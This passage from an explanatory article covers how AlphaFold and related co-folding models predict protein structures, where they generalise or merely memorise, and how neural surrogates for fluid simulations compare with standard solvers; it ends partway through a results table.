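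Shared ancestry can produce patterns similar to those caused by contact. Human and chicken may both have V at position 5 because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Real alignments therefore need many varied sequences to distinguish the effects of contact from those of inheritance.

### One protein's path through AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 first searches several databases for sequences related to the protein's own. The largest database covers 2.2 billion sequences. It also searches the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, for templates, which are measured structures of similar proteins. One of the harder cases for AlphaFold 2 was ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19.

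The network then works with two tables of numbers. One represents the alignment. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, so a chain of 100 amino acids has 10,000 entries. A series of 48 blocks, together called the Evoformer, passes information back and forth between the tables. In simplified form, the alignment changes the entry z for positions i and j as follows:

$$z_{ij}\leftarrow z_{ij}+\sum_s a_{s,i}\,b_{s,j}$$

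where a and b are numbers that the network calculates from sequence s at the two positions. Suppose it represents K as +1 and E as −1. In the invented alignment, positions 2 and 6 contribute −1 for every species, a total of −4. If V is +1 and I is −1, positions 2 and 5 contribute +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to zero. The real network uses lists of numbers and learns what they should be, so its designers did not have to choose a formula for correlation.

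The pair table in turn affects how the network combines information within the alignment. The network also updates each pair using both positions' relationships to third positions, because the distances among any three positions must be consistent. If position 10 is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from position 40, and position 40 is 6 Å from position 70, then positions 10 and 70 can be at most 11 Å apart. The design makes this rule easier to learn but does not enforce it.

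Next, the structure module places the atoms. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid triangle. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network moves and rotates them in several rounds. At first the triangles do not have to stay joined in a chain, so the network can correct one part without shifting the rest. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another.

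The program feeds its results back through the whole network, for four passes in all, a process DeepMind calls recycling. To see how a prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues extracted a structure after every Evoformer block, 192 structures in total. For an easier protein called LmrP, the correct shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, the network rearranged the structure several times and needed nearly all the blocks.

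A short physics-based calculation then repairs faulty bonds and colliding atoms. This makes the structure chemically plausible but no more accurate by the usual measures.

AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well its predicted distances to nearby amino acids will match the measured structure. In a test on 10,795 chains newer than the training data, a line fitted to the results gave an actual score of about 89 for chains with an average confidence of 90. The correlation between confidence and actual score was 0.76, so confidence was informative but could be well off for a particular protein.

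### Training and the need for relatives

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on measured structures released by April 2018. The main loss compares the predicted and measured positions of every atom i as seen from every amino acid k. Leaving out scaling constants, it is

$$L=\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(c,\;\lVert x_i^{(k)}-y_i^{(k)}\rVert\right)$$

where x is the predicted position, y is the measured one and c is a cap on the error. Because the loss uses each amino acid's own viewpoint, turning the whole molecule makes no difference, but a mirror image counts as wrong. The researchers also hid some letters in the alignments and trained the network to fill them in. Finally, they had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences and used the most confident predictions to train a new network.

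AlphaFold 2 still depends on evolutionary evidence, which it takes from an alignment of related protein sequences. Its accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and adding more than 100 helps little. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the alignment helps the network find the rough shape and matters less for refining it.

General-purpose AI systems also benefit from such data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that coding agents predict structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI describes models that can design new proteins but are clearly weak at predicting complete structures.

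### The blind tests

Every two years, an assessment called CASP tests predictors on proteins whose structures are not yet public. The original AlphaFold ranked first in 2018. *Before and after AlphaFold2* explains that it predicted distances between amino acids and then searched for a shape that fitted them.

AlphaFold's lead was much larger at CASP14 in 2020. Across 87 domains, which are sections of a protein that fold as units, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 Å. The backbone error is the root-mean-square error in position after overlaying the predicted and experimental structures and dropping the worst 5% of positions.

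AlphaFold 2's lead was clearest on the hardest targets, where it usually scored above 80 out of 100 while the second-best predictions scored below 60, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. A score below 60 means the overall arrangement is roughly right, and one above 80 means most of the details are right too. During the round, one assessor remarked that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the competition, with a median error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer chains that had no close match in the training data.

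By CASP16 in 2024, predicting the structure of single domains had become almost routine. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for every target. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) see barely any room to improve backbone predictions, although irregular regions and the effects of mutations remain difficult to predict.

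Predictions are much less reliable for complexes of several proteins than for single proteins. More than 30% of the CASP16 targets in this category were highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Antibodies bound to their antigens were particularly hard. The best groups beat the standard AlphaFold programs by improving the alignments, generating many candidate structures and selecting among them.

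At CASP17 in 2026, a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin placed first in several categories, including protein complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team's program also generates candidate structures, using several prediction engines, and selects the best. The report gives rankings but no accuracy figures, so it does not show how much the hardest predictions have improved.

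### AlphaFold 3 and drug molecules

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to proteins combined with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 is therefore a co-folding model, which means it predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it.

AlphaFold 2's triangles suit amino acids but not arbitrary molecules, so AlphaFold 3 replaces them with a diffusion module that works on individual atoms. Like GenCast, the module starts from noise, in this case random atom positions. Learning to remove a little noise teaches the network about bonds between neighbouring atoms, and learning to remove a lot teaches it about overall shape. AlphaFold 3 also processes the alignment much more briefly than AlphaFold 2 does, then passes all the information from it through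 the pair table.

Diffusion can cause the model to invent a compact structure for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues reduced this problem by training the model on additional predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version, in which such stretches appear as long loops. The invented parts usually have very low confidence scores. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues that no generative model can avoid such errors entirely, and that scientists therefore need independent knowledge of proteins to filter them out.

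Abramson and colleagues compared AlphaFold with physics-based methods on docking, the task of finding how a small molecule sits in a protein. Docking programs such as Vina try many positions and score each with approximate formulas for the forces between atoms. The test set was 428 complexes from a benchmark called PoseBusters. A prediction succeeded if the small molecule's error was below 2 Å after the predicted pocket around it was aligned with the measured one.

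AlphaFold 3 did much better than Vina on a benchmark of 428 complexes (P = 2.27 × 10⁻¹³). At that sample size, a P value this low corresponds to a lead of roughly 20 to 25 percentage points in success rate. Vina started from the protein structure measured in the same complex, an advantage a drug designer would not normally have. AlphaFold 3 received only the protein's sequence and a description of the small molecule's chemical bonds. The version tested was trained on structures released by September 2019, and the benchmark structures came out in 2021 or later.

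The benchmark was not filtered to remove proteins that resembled ones in the training data, and this may have helped AlphaFold 3. *Assessing AlphaFold 3 for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances Docking in Protein Structures* (Gong, Zhou and Huang, 2025) reports a success rate of about 74.5% on complexes from AlphaFold 3's training data and 55.8% on newer ones.

Training on more examples of drug-like molecules seems to improve predictions. Inc. Russia reports that OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, made highly accurate predictions for about a third of 1,056 test complexes. After further training on 20,167 confidential structures from five drug companies, it did so for more than half. The work has not yet passed peer review.

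### Folding, motion and binding strength

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final structure but not how the chain folds into it. The 192 intermediate structures for ORF8 are stages in a calculation that began with every amino acid at the same point, which is impossible for a real chain. AlphaFold doesn't need to model folding for much the same reason that the orbit network didn't need the law of gravity. Both networks can predict the answer from other regularities.

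Many proteins switch between shapes as they work. Cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs target, is open when nothing is bound to it and closes around certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. Running it many times with different random noise does not reproduce the mixture of shapes found in solution. Researchers have obtained alternative shapes from earlier AlphaFold versions by varying the alignment, but this does not show how much time a protein spends in each shape. CASP has only begun to test predictions of these mixtures. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) reports two among the 101 experimental targets of CASP16.

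A predicted structure does not show how strongly two molecules bind. Two drugs can occupy almost the same position in the same pocket, yet one can bind a hundred times as strongly because their binding free energies differ by 2.8 kilocalories per mole. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, point out that structure predictors usually learn only from molecules that do bind. The predictors' confidence scores therefore describe how two molecules would fit together if they bound, and many designed proteins that score well with AlphaFold 3 fail to bind in the laboratory. In an analysis of 3,766 designs, adding physics-based measures helped distinguish those that bound from those that did not.

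Some newer models address binding more directly. Boltz-2 has a component trained to predict how strongly molecules bind. The research organisation Biohub (2026) says that its structure predictor ESMFold2 helped design proteins that bound strongly to five medically important targets in laboratory tests. The result is promising for design, but it does not show how accurately ESMFold2 can rank arbitrary pairs of molecules by binding strength.

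How quickly molecules separate is even harder to predict, because it depends on short-lived shapes that rarely appear in the Protein Data Bank. Lu and Huang describe a project to design proteins that release their partners quickly. The researchers had to specify the strained intermediate shape by hand, because generative models trained on stable structures could not generate it.

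## Where protein predictors fail on unfamiliar molecules

*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 places 80.5% of small molecules in the second version of the PoseBusters benchmark within 2 Å of their measured position, or 93.2% when it is also given the location of the pocket. But in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) found that 87% of PoseBusters complexes score above 50 out of 100 for similarity to a complex in the training data. Drug designers often work with molecules unlike any in that data. Co-folding models do much worse on these molecules, though they remain fairly accurate about the protein itself.

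### Pockets that should no longer bind

A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered binding pockets so that the ligand should leave, then checked whether the co-folding models AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 moved it.

Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP's phosphate groups are negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket hold them in place. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains came within 3.5 Å of ATP. In one version, they chose each replacement to differ as much as possible in polarity p and volume v, using the distance

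$$d=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta p}{\sigma_p}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta v}{\sigma_v}\right)^2}$$

where each σ is a standard deviation that puts the two properties on the same scale. Small alanine became bulky tryptophan, for example, at a distance of 4.23.

| New amino acids in the pocket | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None (original protein) | 61% | All four found the binding position |
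| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All four kept ATP in nearly the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and avoids water | 0% | Two kept ATP in the pocket, and two moved it only partly |
| The most dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All four kept ATP in the original site |

The percentages come from physics-based simulations that push ATP in and out of the pocket and then correct for the push. The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because these simulations suggest ATP would still bind much of the time. The other two results are more serious. In some of the predicted structures, atoms of ATP even overlapped with atoms of the protein.

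Because CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, Masters and colleagues repeated the test on another enzyme, MEK1, bound to an inhibitor. None of the four models had trained on this complex. Three models kept the inhibitor in almost the same place after every change, and the fourth never placed it correctly.

They also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard docking set. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, it placed 78% of ligands correctly in the original proteins. After the changes destroyed the pocket, it still placed 42 to 52% in the original position, depending on the type of change. AlphaFold 3 therefore responded to some of the changes, but it kept more than half of its correct placements.

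Changing the ligand instead of the protein gave more varied results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which removes its ability to form hydrogen bonds and makes it bulkier. In simulation, the chance of binding fell from 91% to 81% with one methyl group, 6% with two and zero with three. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out gradually, while Boltz-1 still placed it close to the original site even with every position methylated. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. The researchers count this as the expected response, but their simulation suggests it was too early.

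The models' inputs partly explain these failures. A protein with 11 altered amino acids still has the same relatives, so the alignment still describes a family of proteins that bind ATP. Like the network that predicted orbits without the law of gravity, the models can do well on ordinary cases without calculating the forces involved. However, the evidence that the ligands should leave the altered proteins comes from simulation and chemical reasoning, not laboratory tests.

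### Accuracy falls with similarity

Altered pockets are artificial, so they do not show how often the problem affects real complexes. Škrinjar and colleagues collected 2,600 measured complexes released after September 2021, when the training data for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix, another open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, ended. They call the benchmark Runs N' Poses. For each complex they searched the training data for the closest match, using the score

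$$\text{similarity}=100\times c\times S$$

Here c is the fraction of the pocket that is also present in the training complex, and S measures how much the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. If 90% of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by half, the similarity is 45.

A prediction counted as a success if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and its distances to the surrounding protein atoms were mostly right. For all four models, the success rate rose steadily with similarity to the training data.

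A physics-based docking program did about equally well at every level of similarity when it started from the protein's measured shape, which suggests that the unfamiliar complexes were not simply harder. That shape is not available for a new complex, and when the researchers gave the program AlphaFold 3's predicted protein instead, its accuracy also fell for unfamiliar complexes. Docking therefore does not easily solve the problem, because it needs a pocket shape that is correct in fine detail.

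For complexes that closely resembled the training data, a very simple copying method came close to AlphaFold 3's success rate when the researchers counted only the ligand's position. They took the ligand from the closest training complex, laid the new ligand over it and adjusted the result slightly. The method is not a practical competitor because it requires picking the best match, and the researchers used the true answer to do that.

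The models mostly failed on new ligand positions in familiar pockets. They usually found the pocket, and in about nine of ten cases they also predicted the arrangement of amino acids around it well. Even complexes with a similarity of only 30 to 40 had, on average, a training match that shared more than 60% of the protein's sequence. Common checks for novelty don't detect whether a ligand's position is new, because two ligands with different chemical formulas can sit in almost the same position.

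More training data helped only in some ways. The models did better on ligands with over 100 close relatives in the training data, such as the building blocks of DNA, which occur in many different proteins. But Boltz-2, which trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries, was not discernibly better than Boltz-1 on complexes equally similar to their training data. The extra entries mainly gave more of the test complexes a close match.

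Adding physical rules during prediction also had a limited effect. In 23.4% of predictions the ligand was too close to the protein, and in 16% part of the ligand was a mirror image of the molecule requested. A version of Boltz-1 that steers each structure away from such errors fixed most of them, so its wrong answers were more often physically possible, but its accuracy still depended just as much on similarity.

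### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two folds, often when they bind another molecule. A predictor that had learned the energies involved should be able to find both. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested AlphaFold on 92 such proteins. Both folds were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data for all 92 proteins, and probably in AlphaFold 3's for 78 of them.

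The researchers made more than 280,000 predictions, using both versions of AlphaFold and several methods for predicting alternative shapes. Together, these predictions included both folds for 32 proteins, or 35%. AlphaFold 3 alone predicted both folds for seven proteins. The most successful method, AF-cluster, predicted both for 18. It sorts the alignment into groups of similar sequences and makes a prediction from each group.

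The researchers then tried seven proteins whose second fold became known only after training. About 280,000 more predictions produced both folds for just one of them. That rate is well below 35%, but seven proteins is a small sample. If the true success rate were still 35%, one success or none would happen about a quarter of the time.

The case for memorization therefore also depends on other evidence. The alignments for 56 of the proteins contained evolutionary signs of both folds, yet AlphaFold 2 failed to predict both folds for 35 of them. Its confidence scores were also misleading. About 30% of all AF-cluster predictions, but nearly 70% of the highest-ranked ones, matched neither known fold. When one fold had lower energy than the other, AlphaFold 2 favoured it only half the time, no better than chance.

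In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2024) tested memorization more directly with CFold, a network with the same design as AlphaFold2 but trained on a more limited set of structures. CFold mostly failed to predict alternative folds that were missing from its training data. A January 2026 review, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, reports that newer models still tend to predict a single dominant fold.

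### Single mutations

A single changed amino acid can make a protein unstable. In 2023, Marina Pak, Dmitry Ivankov and colleagues reported that changes in AlphaFold's confidence scores after single mutations correlated very weakly, or not at all, with measured changes in stability.

However, an unchanged structure is often the right prediction. Suppose a folded protein is 8 kilocalories per mole more stable than the unfolded chain, and a mutation lowers that stability by 3. The remaining 5 keep all but about one molecule in 4,000 folded. If the protein started with a margin of only 5 and the mutation lowered it by 6, only about one molecule in six would be folded, and predicting an unchanged structure would be badly misleading. AlphaFold outputs a structure in both cases, because it was trained on proteins that fold and its output cannot indicate that a chain does not.

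AlphaFold can predict some effects of a mutation on structure, even though it is not a reliable guide to stability. In another 2023 study, John McBride, Tsvi Tlusty and colleagues compared 3,901 measured and predicted structures that differed by one to three mutations. The size of the predicted local distortion correlated with the size of the measured one.

### Evidence of real generalisation

The best evidence that these networks can go beyond their training data comes from predicting how single proteins fold. In a 2024 paper, Gustaf Ahdritz, Mohammed AlQuraishi and colleagues retrained OpenFold, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 2 with similar accuracy, on limited data. About 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, were enough to come close to its usual accuracy. They also withheld whole categories of structure. In the harshest version, they trained the network almost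 entirely on proteins built from helices or almost entirely on proteins built from flat sheets, and it still predicted the other kind surprisingly well.

This was a retraining test like the one in which FourCastNet failed on the strongest cyclones, but OpenFold still had the advantage of an alignment for each test protein. Evolutionary signs of contact work the same way whatever the fold. Proteins made mostly of helices can also contain short pieces of sheet.

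James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 had learned an approximate energy function, a measure of how physically favourable a structure is. They proposed that this function guides refinement once the alignment has supplied the rough shape. To test this, they removed the alignment and supplied candidate structures in place of a template. They then used AlphaFold 2's output to rank the candidates by closeness to the real structure, and the rankings were as good as or better than those from the best existing methods.

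This shows that the network can recognise a good structure without evolutionary data, but not that it does so using anything like energy. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* favours the rival view that AlphaFold relies on sophisticated pattern recognition, and the results on fold-switching proteins support it.

Protein predictors have also had practical successes with unfamiliar ligands. Lu and Huang describe a new protein designed to bind the cancer drug exatecan, which appeared in no structure in the main databases of proteins or small molecules. The designers alternated between predicting structures with AlphaFold 3 and redesigning the sequence. They started with contacts proposed by another program, so AlphaFold 3 did not have to find the binding position unaided.

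Predicted protein structures can also help find drugs even when they perform poorly in retrospective tests. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* notes that searches based on AlphaFold 2 structures found new ligands about as well as searches based on measured structures.

### How both findings can be true

The successes and failures mostly concern different tasks. A protein with an unfamiliar fold usually has relatives, and their sequences give AlphaFold new information about which parts of the protein touch. A new drug has no such relatives, so co-folding models have to place it using what they learned from a limited number of measured complexes. Škrinjar and colleagues found predictions that got the protein mostly right but misplaced the ligand. They agree that AlphaFold 2 learned an approximate energy landscape and generalised to proteins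 without similar known structures, but note that it does worse on proteins with no evolutionary relatives.

An energy function with a typical error of 5 kilocalories per mole could reject a badly misfolded candidate that is 50 kilocalories per mole worse than the correct structure, but not decide between two folds that differ by 1. With an energy function this rough, AlphaFold could rank candidate structures well, as Roney and Ovchinnikov found, and still do no better than chance at choosing between the folds of a switching protein.

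In November 2026, Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, examined this more directly by measuring how often Boltz-2 would generate each possible shape, including very rare ones. Hasyim's method changes some of the random numbers from which Boltz-2 builds a structure, generates a new structure and decides whether to keep it. Shapes that have already appeared often receive a higher penalty V. The chance of moving from shape s to shape s′ is

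$$a=\min\left(1,\;e^{V(s)-V(s')}\right)$$

The method always accepts a move from a penalty of 3 to a penalty of 1, but accepts the reverse move only 14% of the time. This drives the search toward rare shapes. Weighting each result by $e^{V}$, where $V$ is its penalty, then recovers how often the unmodified model would produce it.

Boltz-2 often generated realistic protein shapes but in unrealistic proportions. In experiments, chignolin, a protein of ten amino acids, is unfolded about 45% of the time. Boltz-2 gave it a 0.0025% chance of being outside the folded state, equivalent to an energy error of about 6 kilocalories per mole.

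EF-Tu is a bacterial protein that delivers amino acids to the cell's protein-building machinery. Boltz-2 was trained on its compact and open forms, but also produced a half-open form that was not in the training data. A standard physics-based energy calculation found a stable point at that shape, which Hasyim takes as a sign that the model learned physics. A second calculation, with a different energy model, found no such point, so the evidence only partly supports this interpretation. When Hasyim added GDP, a molecule that favours the open form in experiments, Boltz-2 gave that form a 0.0009% chance.

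Hasyim also examined three complexes from Runs N' Poses. In one, Boltz-2 predicted the correct ligand position 74% of the time, even though that position had little similarity to any in the training data. In another, every position it favoured was 20 to 28 Å from the correct one and much more similar to training examples. The third could not be used to tell learning from memorisation, because the correct position resembled training examples. These are case studies of one model, but they suggest that learning and memorisation can occur in the same network.

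### Newer systems and designed proteins

Developers claim better results on unfamiliar targets for several 2026 systems. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, announced in February that its new drug design engine more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult generalisation benchmark. The engine is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test.

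Openly available models have made less visible progress. In *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) tested several of them on FoldBench, a general benchmark, and on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses. They also tested their own method, SoupFold, which converts the pair tables of several models into a common form and averages them before generating a structure.

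| Model | Ligand success, FoldBench | Ligand success, unfamiliar complexes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61% | 29% |
| Protenix | 63% | 21% |
| Protenix with SoupFold | 66% | 26% |
| ESMFold2 | 64% | 28% |
| ESMFold2 with SoupFold | 68% | 29% |

The percentages for unfamiliar complexes are consistent with a set of only 90 complexes. If that is the set's size, AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2 differ by a single complex. Jang and colleagues were promoting SoupFold, but they had no stake in how the other models ranked. SoupFold raised the success rates of Protenix and ESMFold2 on both benchmarks, but even with it, neither surpassed AlphaFold 3 alone on the unfamiliar complexes.

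Designers of new proteins face a related problem, because their designs are deliberately unfamiliar. In *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, Overath and colleagues (2025) collected 3,766 designed proteins that laboratories had tested for binding to 15 targets. They predicted every complex again with AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1, and calculated more than 200 measures of structure, energy and confidence. Lu and Huang cite this analysis in support of physics-based measures, which here filter learned predictions rather than replace them.

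Better learned scores may reduce the need for that filter. Anthropic claims state-of-the-art results from combining the scores of ESMFold2 and a newer version of Protenix on 3,532 of these designs. Laboratory tests had confirmed that 391 of them (11%) bind. This is the company's own benchmark, run with its own AI system on designs whose laboratory results were already known.

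## Neural substitutes for fluid and atomic simulations

Engineers who train a surrogate on a fluid or atomic simulation can check it by rerunning the simulation under any conditions they like, whereas biologists can check a predicted protein structure only if a laboratory has measured the real one. The surrogate's failures are therefore much easier to measure, although, like a climate emulator, it can at best match its simulator. The main problems are errors that build up over long fluid simulations and predicted forces that are too weak in strained materials.

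### The Fourier neural operator

A fluid simulation solves a partial differential equation, which relates how a quantity changes over time to how it varies in space. For a fluid in two dimensions, one form of the Navier–Stokes equation describes the vorticity ω, a measure of local spin:

$$\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial t}+u\cdot\nabla\omega=\nu\nabla^2\omega+f$$

Here u is the velocity, ν is the viscosity, and f is any outside stirring. The second term carries the vorticity along with the flow, and the term with ν smooths the vorticity out.

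Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, introduced a network that maps one such field directly to another, for example the vorticity now to the vorticity later. It relies on the Fourier transform, which describes a field as a sum of waves of different lengths. The network first converts the values at each point x into a longer list of numbers, v(x), and then applies four layers of the form

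$$v_{j+1}(x)=\sigma\Big(W\,v_j(x)+\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(R\cdot\mathcal{F}v_j\big)(x)\Big)$$

Each layer works as follows:

1. The Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}$, splits the field into waves.
2. The layer multiplies the longest waves by learned weights, R, and discards the others. Li and colleagues found that 12 frequencies in each dimension were enough.
3. The inverse transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, turns the result back into a field.
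4. The layer adds a local term, Wv, which recombines the numbers at each point separately.
5. A simple nonlinear function, σ, changes every value.

Suppose the field along a line is 2cos(x) + 0.1cos(20x). If the second step keeps only the 12 lowest frequencies, it can rescale the cos(x) wave but drops the cos(20x) wave, which then passes only through the local term. The nonlinear function can also create new short waves. For example, squaring cos(x) gives ½ + ½cos(2x), which contains a wave half as long.

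Every wave spans the whole field, so a single layer can carry information across it, as the review *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) points out. GraphCast needs long connections in its mesh to do this. The weights also apply to waves instead of grid points, so a network trained on a 64 × 64 grid can run on a 256 × 256 one.

In the original tests, the network's error was below 1% for a fairly viscous fluid (ν = 0.001) and 8% for a more turbulent one (ν = 0.0001). On the 256 × 256 grid, the network took 0.005 seconds and a standard solver took 2.2 seconds, 440 times as long.

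### Fair comparisons with standard solvers

A standard solver can also run faster at lower accuracy. In two dimensions, halving the number of grid points along each side leaves a quarter of the points and usually permits time steps twice as long, so the computation falls by a factor of eight. Going from 256 points per side to 32 cuts it by a factor of about 500. A network with an error of several per cent can therefore be hundreds of times faster than a very precise solver but no faster than a standard solver with the same error.

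In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) proposed two rules for comparing machine learning fairly with standard solvers. Researchers should compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and should choose a standard method that is efficient for the problem. McGreivy and Hakim found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on a fluid-related equation. Of these, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 appeared to make a fair comparison, and the other two were unclear.

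They then repeated ten of the comparisons against stronger solvers, which beat the learned method in seven. In one case, a claimed 24-fold speedup became a tenfold slowdown. The Fourier neural operator's advantage shrank from 1,000-fold to sevenfold. The stronger solver in that comparison divided the area into only 49 cells and described the flow within each with a polynomial.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. In a random sample of papers on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned a positive or negative result. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones.

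The audit's verdicts depend on the two researchers' judgement of which solvers are efficient, although they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Their search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather and climate, so the 79% figure does not cover GraphCast, which was compared with a leading operational forecast.

One of the ten repeated comparisons came from a paper led by Johannes Brandstetter. In *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, a commentary on the audit, Brandstetter (2024) did not dispute that fair comparison is a problem and called for stronger benchmark problems.

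A later study, *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026), is more favourable to surrogates. It tested a modified Fourier neural operator against well-chosen standard solvers on three problems. Andrew Stuart helped design the original operator, and the comparison favours the network by leaving out the computation needed to train it. At low to moderate accuracy, the network was faster on all three problems, by roughly ten times for turbulent flow. It could not reach high accuracy on any of them, so the standard solvers won there.

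A neural network predicting how water seeps through the ground had an error of 0.92% with 1,000 training examples and 0.49% with 8,000. At that rate, making the network ten times as accurate would take about 2,000 times as much data, and the improvement was already slowing down. The measured trend for the standard solver implies that the same gain would take about 65 times as much computation for each solution, but no training data.

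Part of the network's speed came from hardware. On the groundwater problem, it needed more arithmetic than the solver to reach the same accuracy, but its calculations ran very efficiently on graphics processors.

### Small errors over many steps

Many fluid surrogates, like learned weather models, repeatedly take their own output as input, which makes errors in the shortest waves a particular problem. If a flow contains a long wave with an amplitude of 1 and a short one with an amplitude of 0.001, missing the short wave adds only a millionth as much to the squared error as missing the long one. Training on squared error therefore does little to reduce errors in the short wave.

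Short waves matter later because the Navier–Stokes equation multiplies fields together. For example,

$$\sin(10x)\sin(11x)=\tfrac12\cos(x)-\tfrac12\cos(21x)$$

In a fluid, two short waves can combine to produce a long one. A surrogate that loses the short waves also loses their contribution to the long wave, and after enough time steps the error reaches the large-scale flow.

In 2023, Phillip Lippe and colleagues showed that capturing short waves is crucial for accurate long simulations. Their method, PDE-Refiner, makes a rough prediction, then passes it through the network several more times to correct progressively weaker waves. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) reports that three rounds of correction made long simulations substantially more stable.

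Short waves can also become too strong instead of fading. *On conditional diffusion models for PDE simulations* (2024) tested PDE-Refiner on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos. Early in the run, PDE-Refiner matched the short waves better than any other model tested, but later it made them much too strong. *PDESpectralRefiner* (2025) notes that ordinary squared-error training can also make short waves too strong in this equation.

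Learned weather models seem to forecast better when their data leave out small, fast motions. Fluid surrogates differ because they are trained on fields with correct short waves but have to continue from their own outputs, where those waves are wrong, so their inputs gradually move outside the training distribution.

Huang and Stuart's results are consistent with this. Over 30 steps of turbulent flow, their network's error grew roughly linearly at first, then faster. Training on two or three consecutive steps reduced the error but did not stop its growth. The standard solver's errors also accumulated, but halving its grid spacing made them about 16 times smaller.

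### New viscosities, speeds and shapes

The network in that test received the vorticity and the stirring force as inputs, but not the viscosity, which never changed, so it cannot adjust to a fluid with a different viscosity. Viscosity damps waves exponentially. On a square with sides of length 1 and with viscosity ν = 0.0001, a wave with 16 cycles per side keeps 36% of its amplitude after one unit of time. With ν = 0.001 it keeps 0.004%. A network trained only on the less viscous fluid would preserve waves that should nearly disappear in the more viscous one.

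Changing the speed of a flow has a similar effect. Engineers combine speed U, object size L and viscosity in the Reynolds number:

$$\mathrm{Re}=\frac{UL}{\nu}$$

Flows are smooth at low Reynolds numbers and turbulent at high ones. Doubling a flow's speed or halving its viscosity doubles the number. *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers* (2026) notes that researchers have studied models' transfer between Reynolds numbers less than their performance at those seen in training.

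Some developers hope that large models pretrained on many kinds of physics will transfer better. Park, Koric and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, fine-tuned four of them and trained two smaller networks from scratch, including a Fourier neural operator. For four simulated flows, they reserved the five lowest and five highest Reynolds numbers for testing. Their main measure compares the error with the variation within the true field u:

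$$\mathrm{VRMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{mean}\left[(\hat u-u)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(u)}}$$

A value of 1 is about as bad as predicting the field's average everywhere. These are the results with the most training data that all the models shared, for a short stretch of 11 frames and the full run of 91:

| Simulated flow | Fourier neural operator, short / full | GPhyT (pretrained), short / full | Walrus (pretrained), short / full |
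|---|---|---|---|
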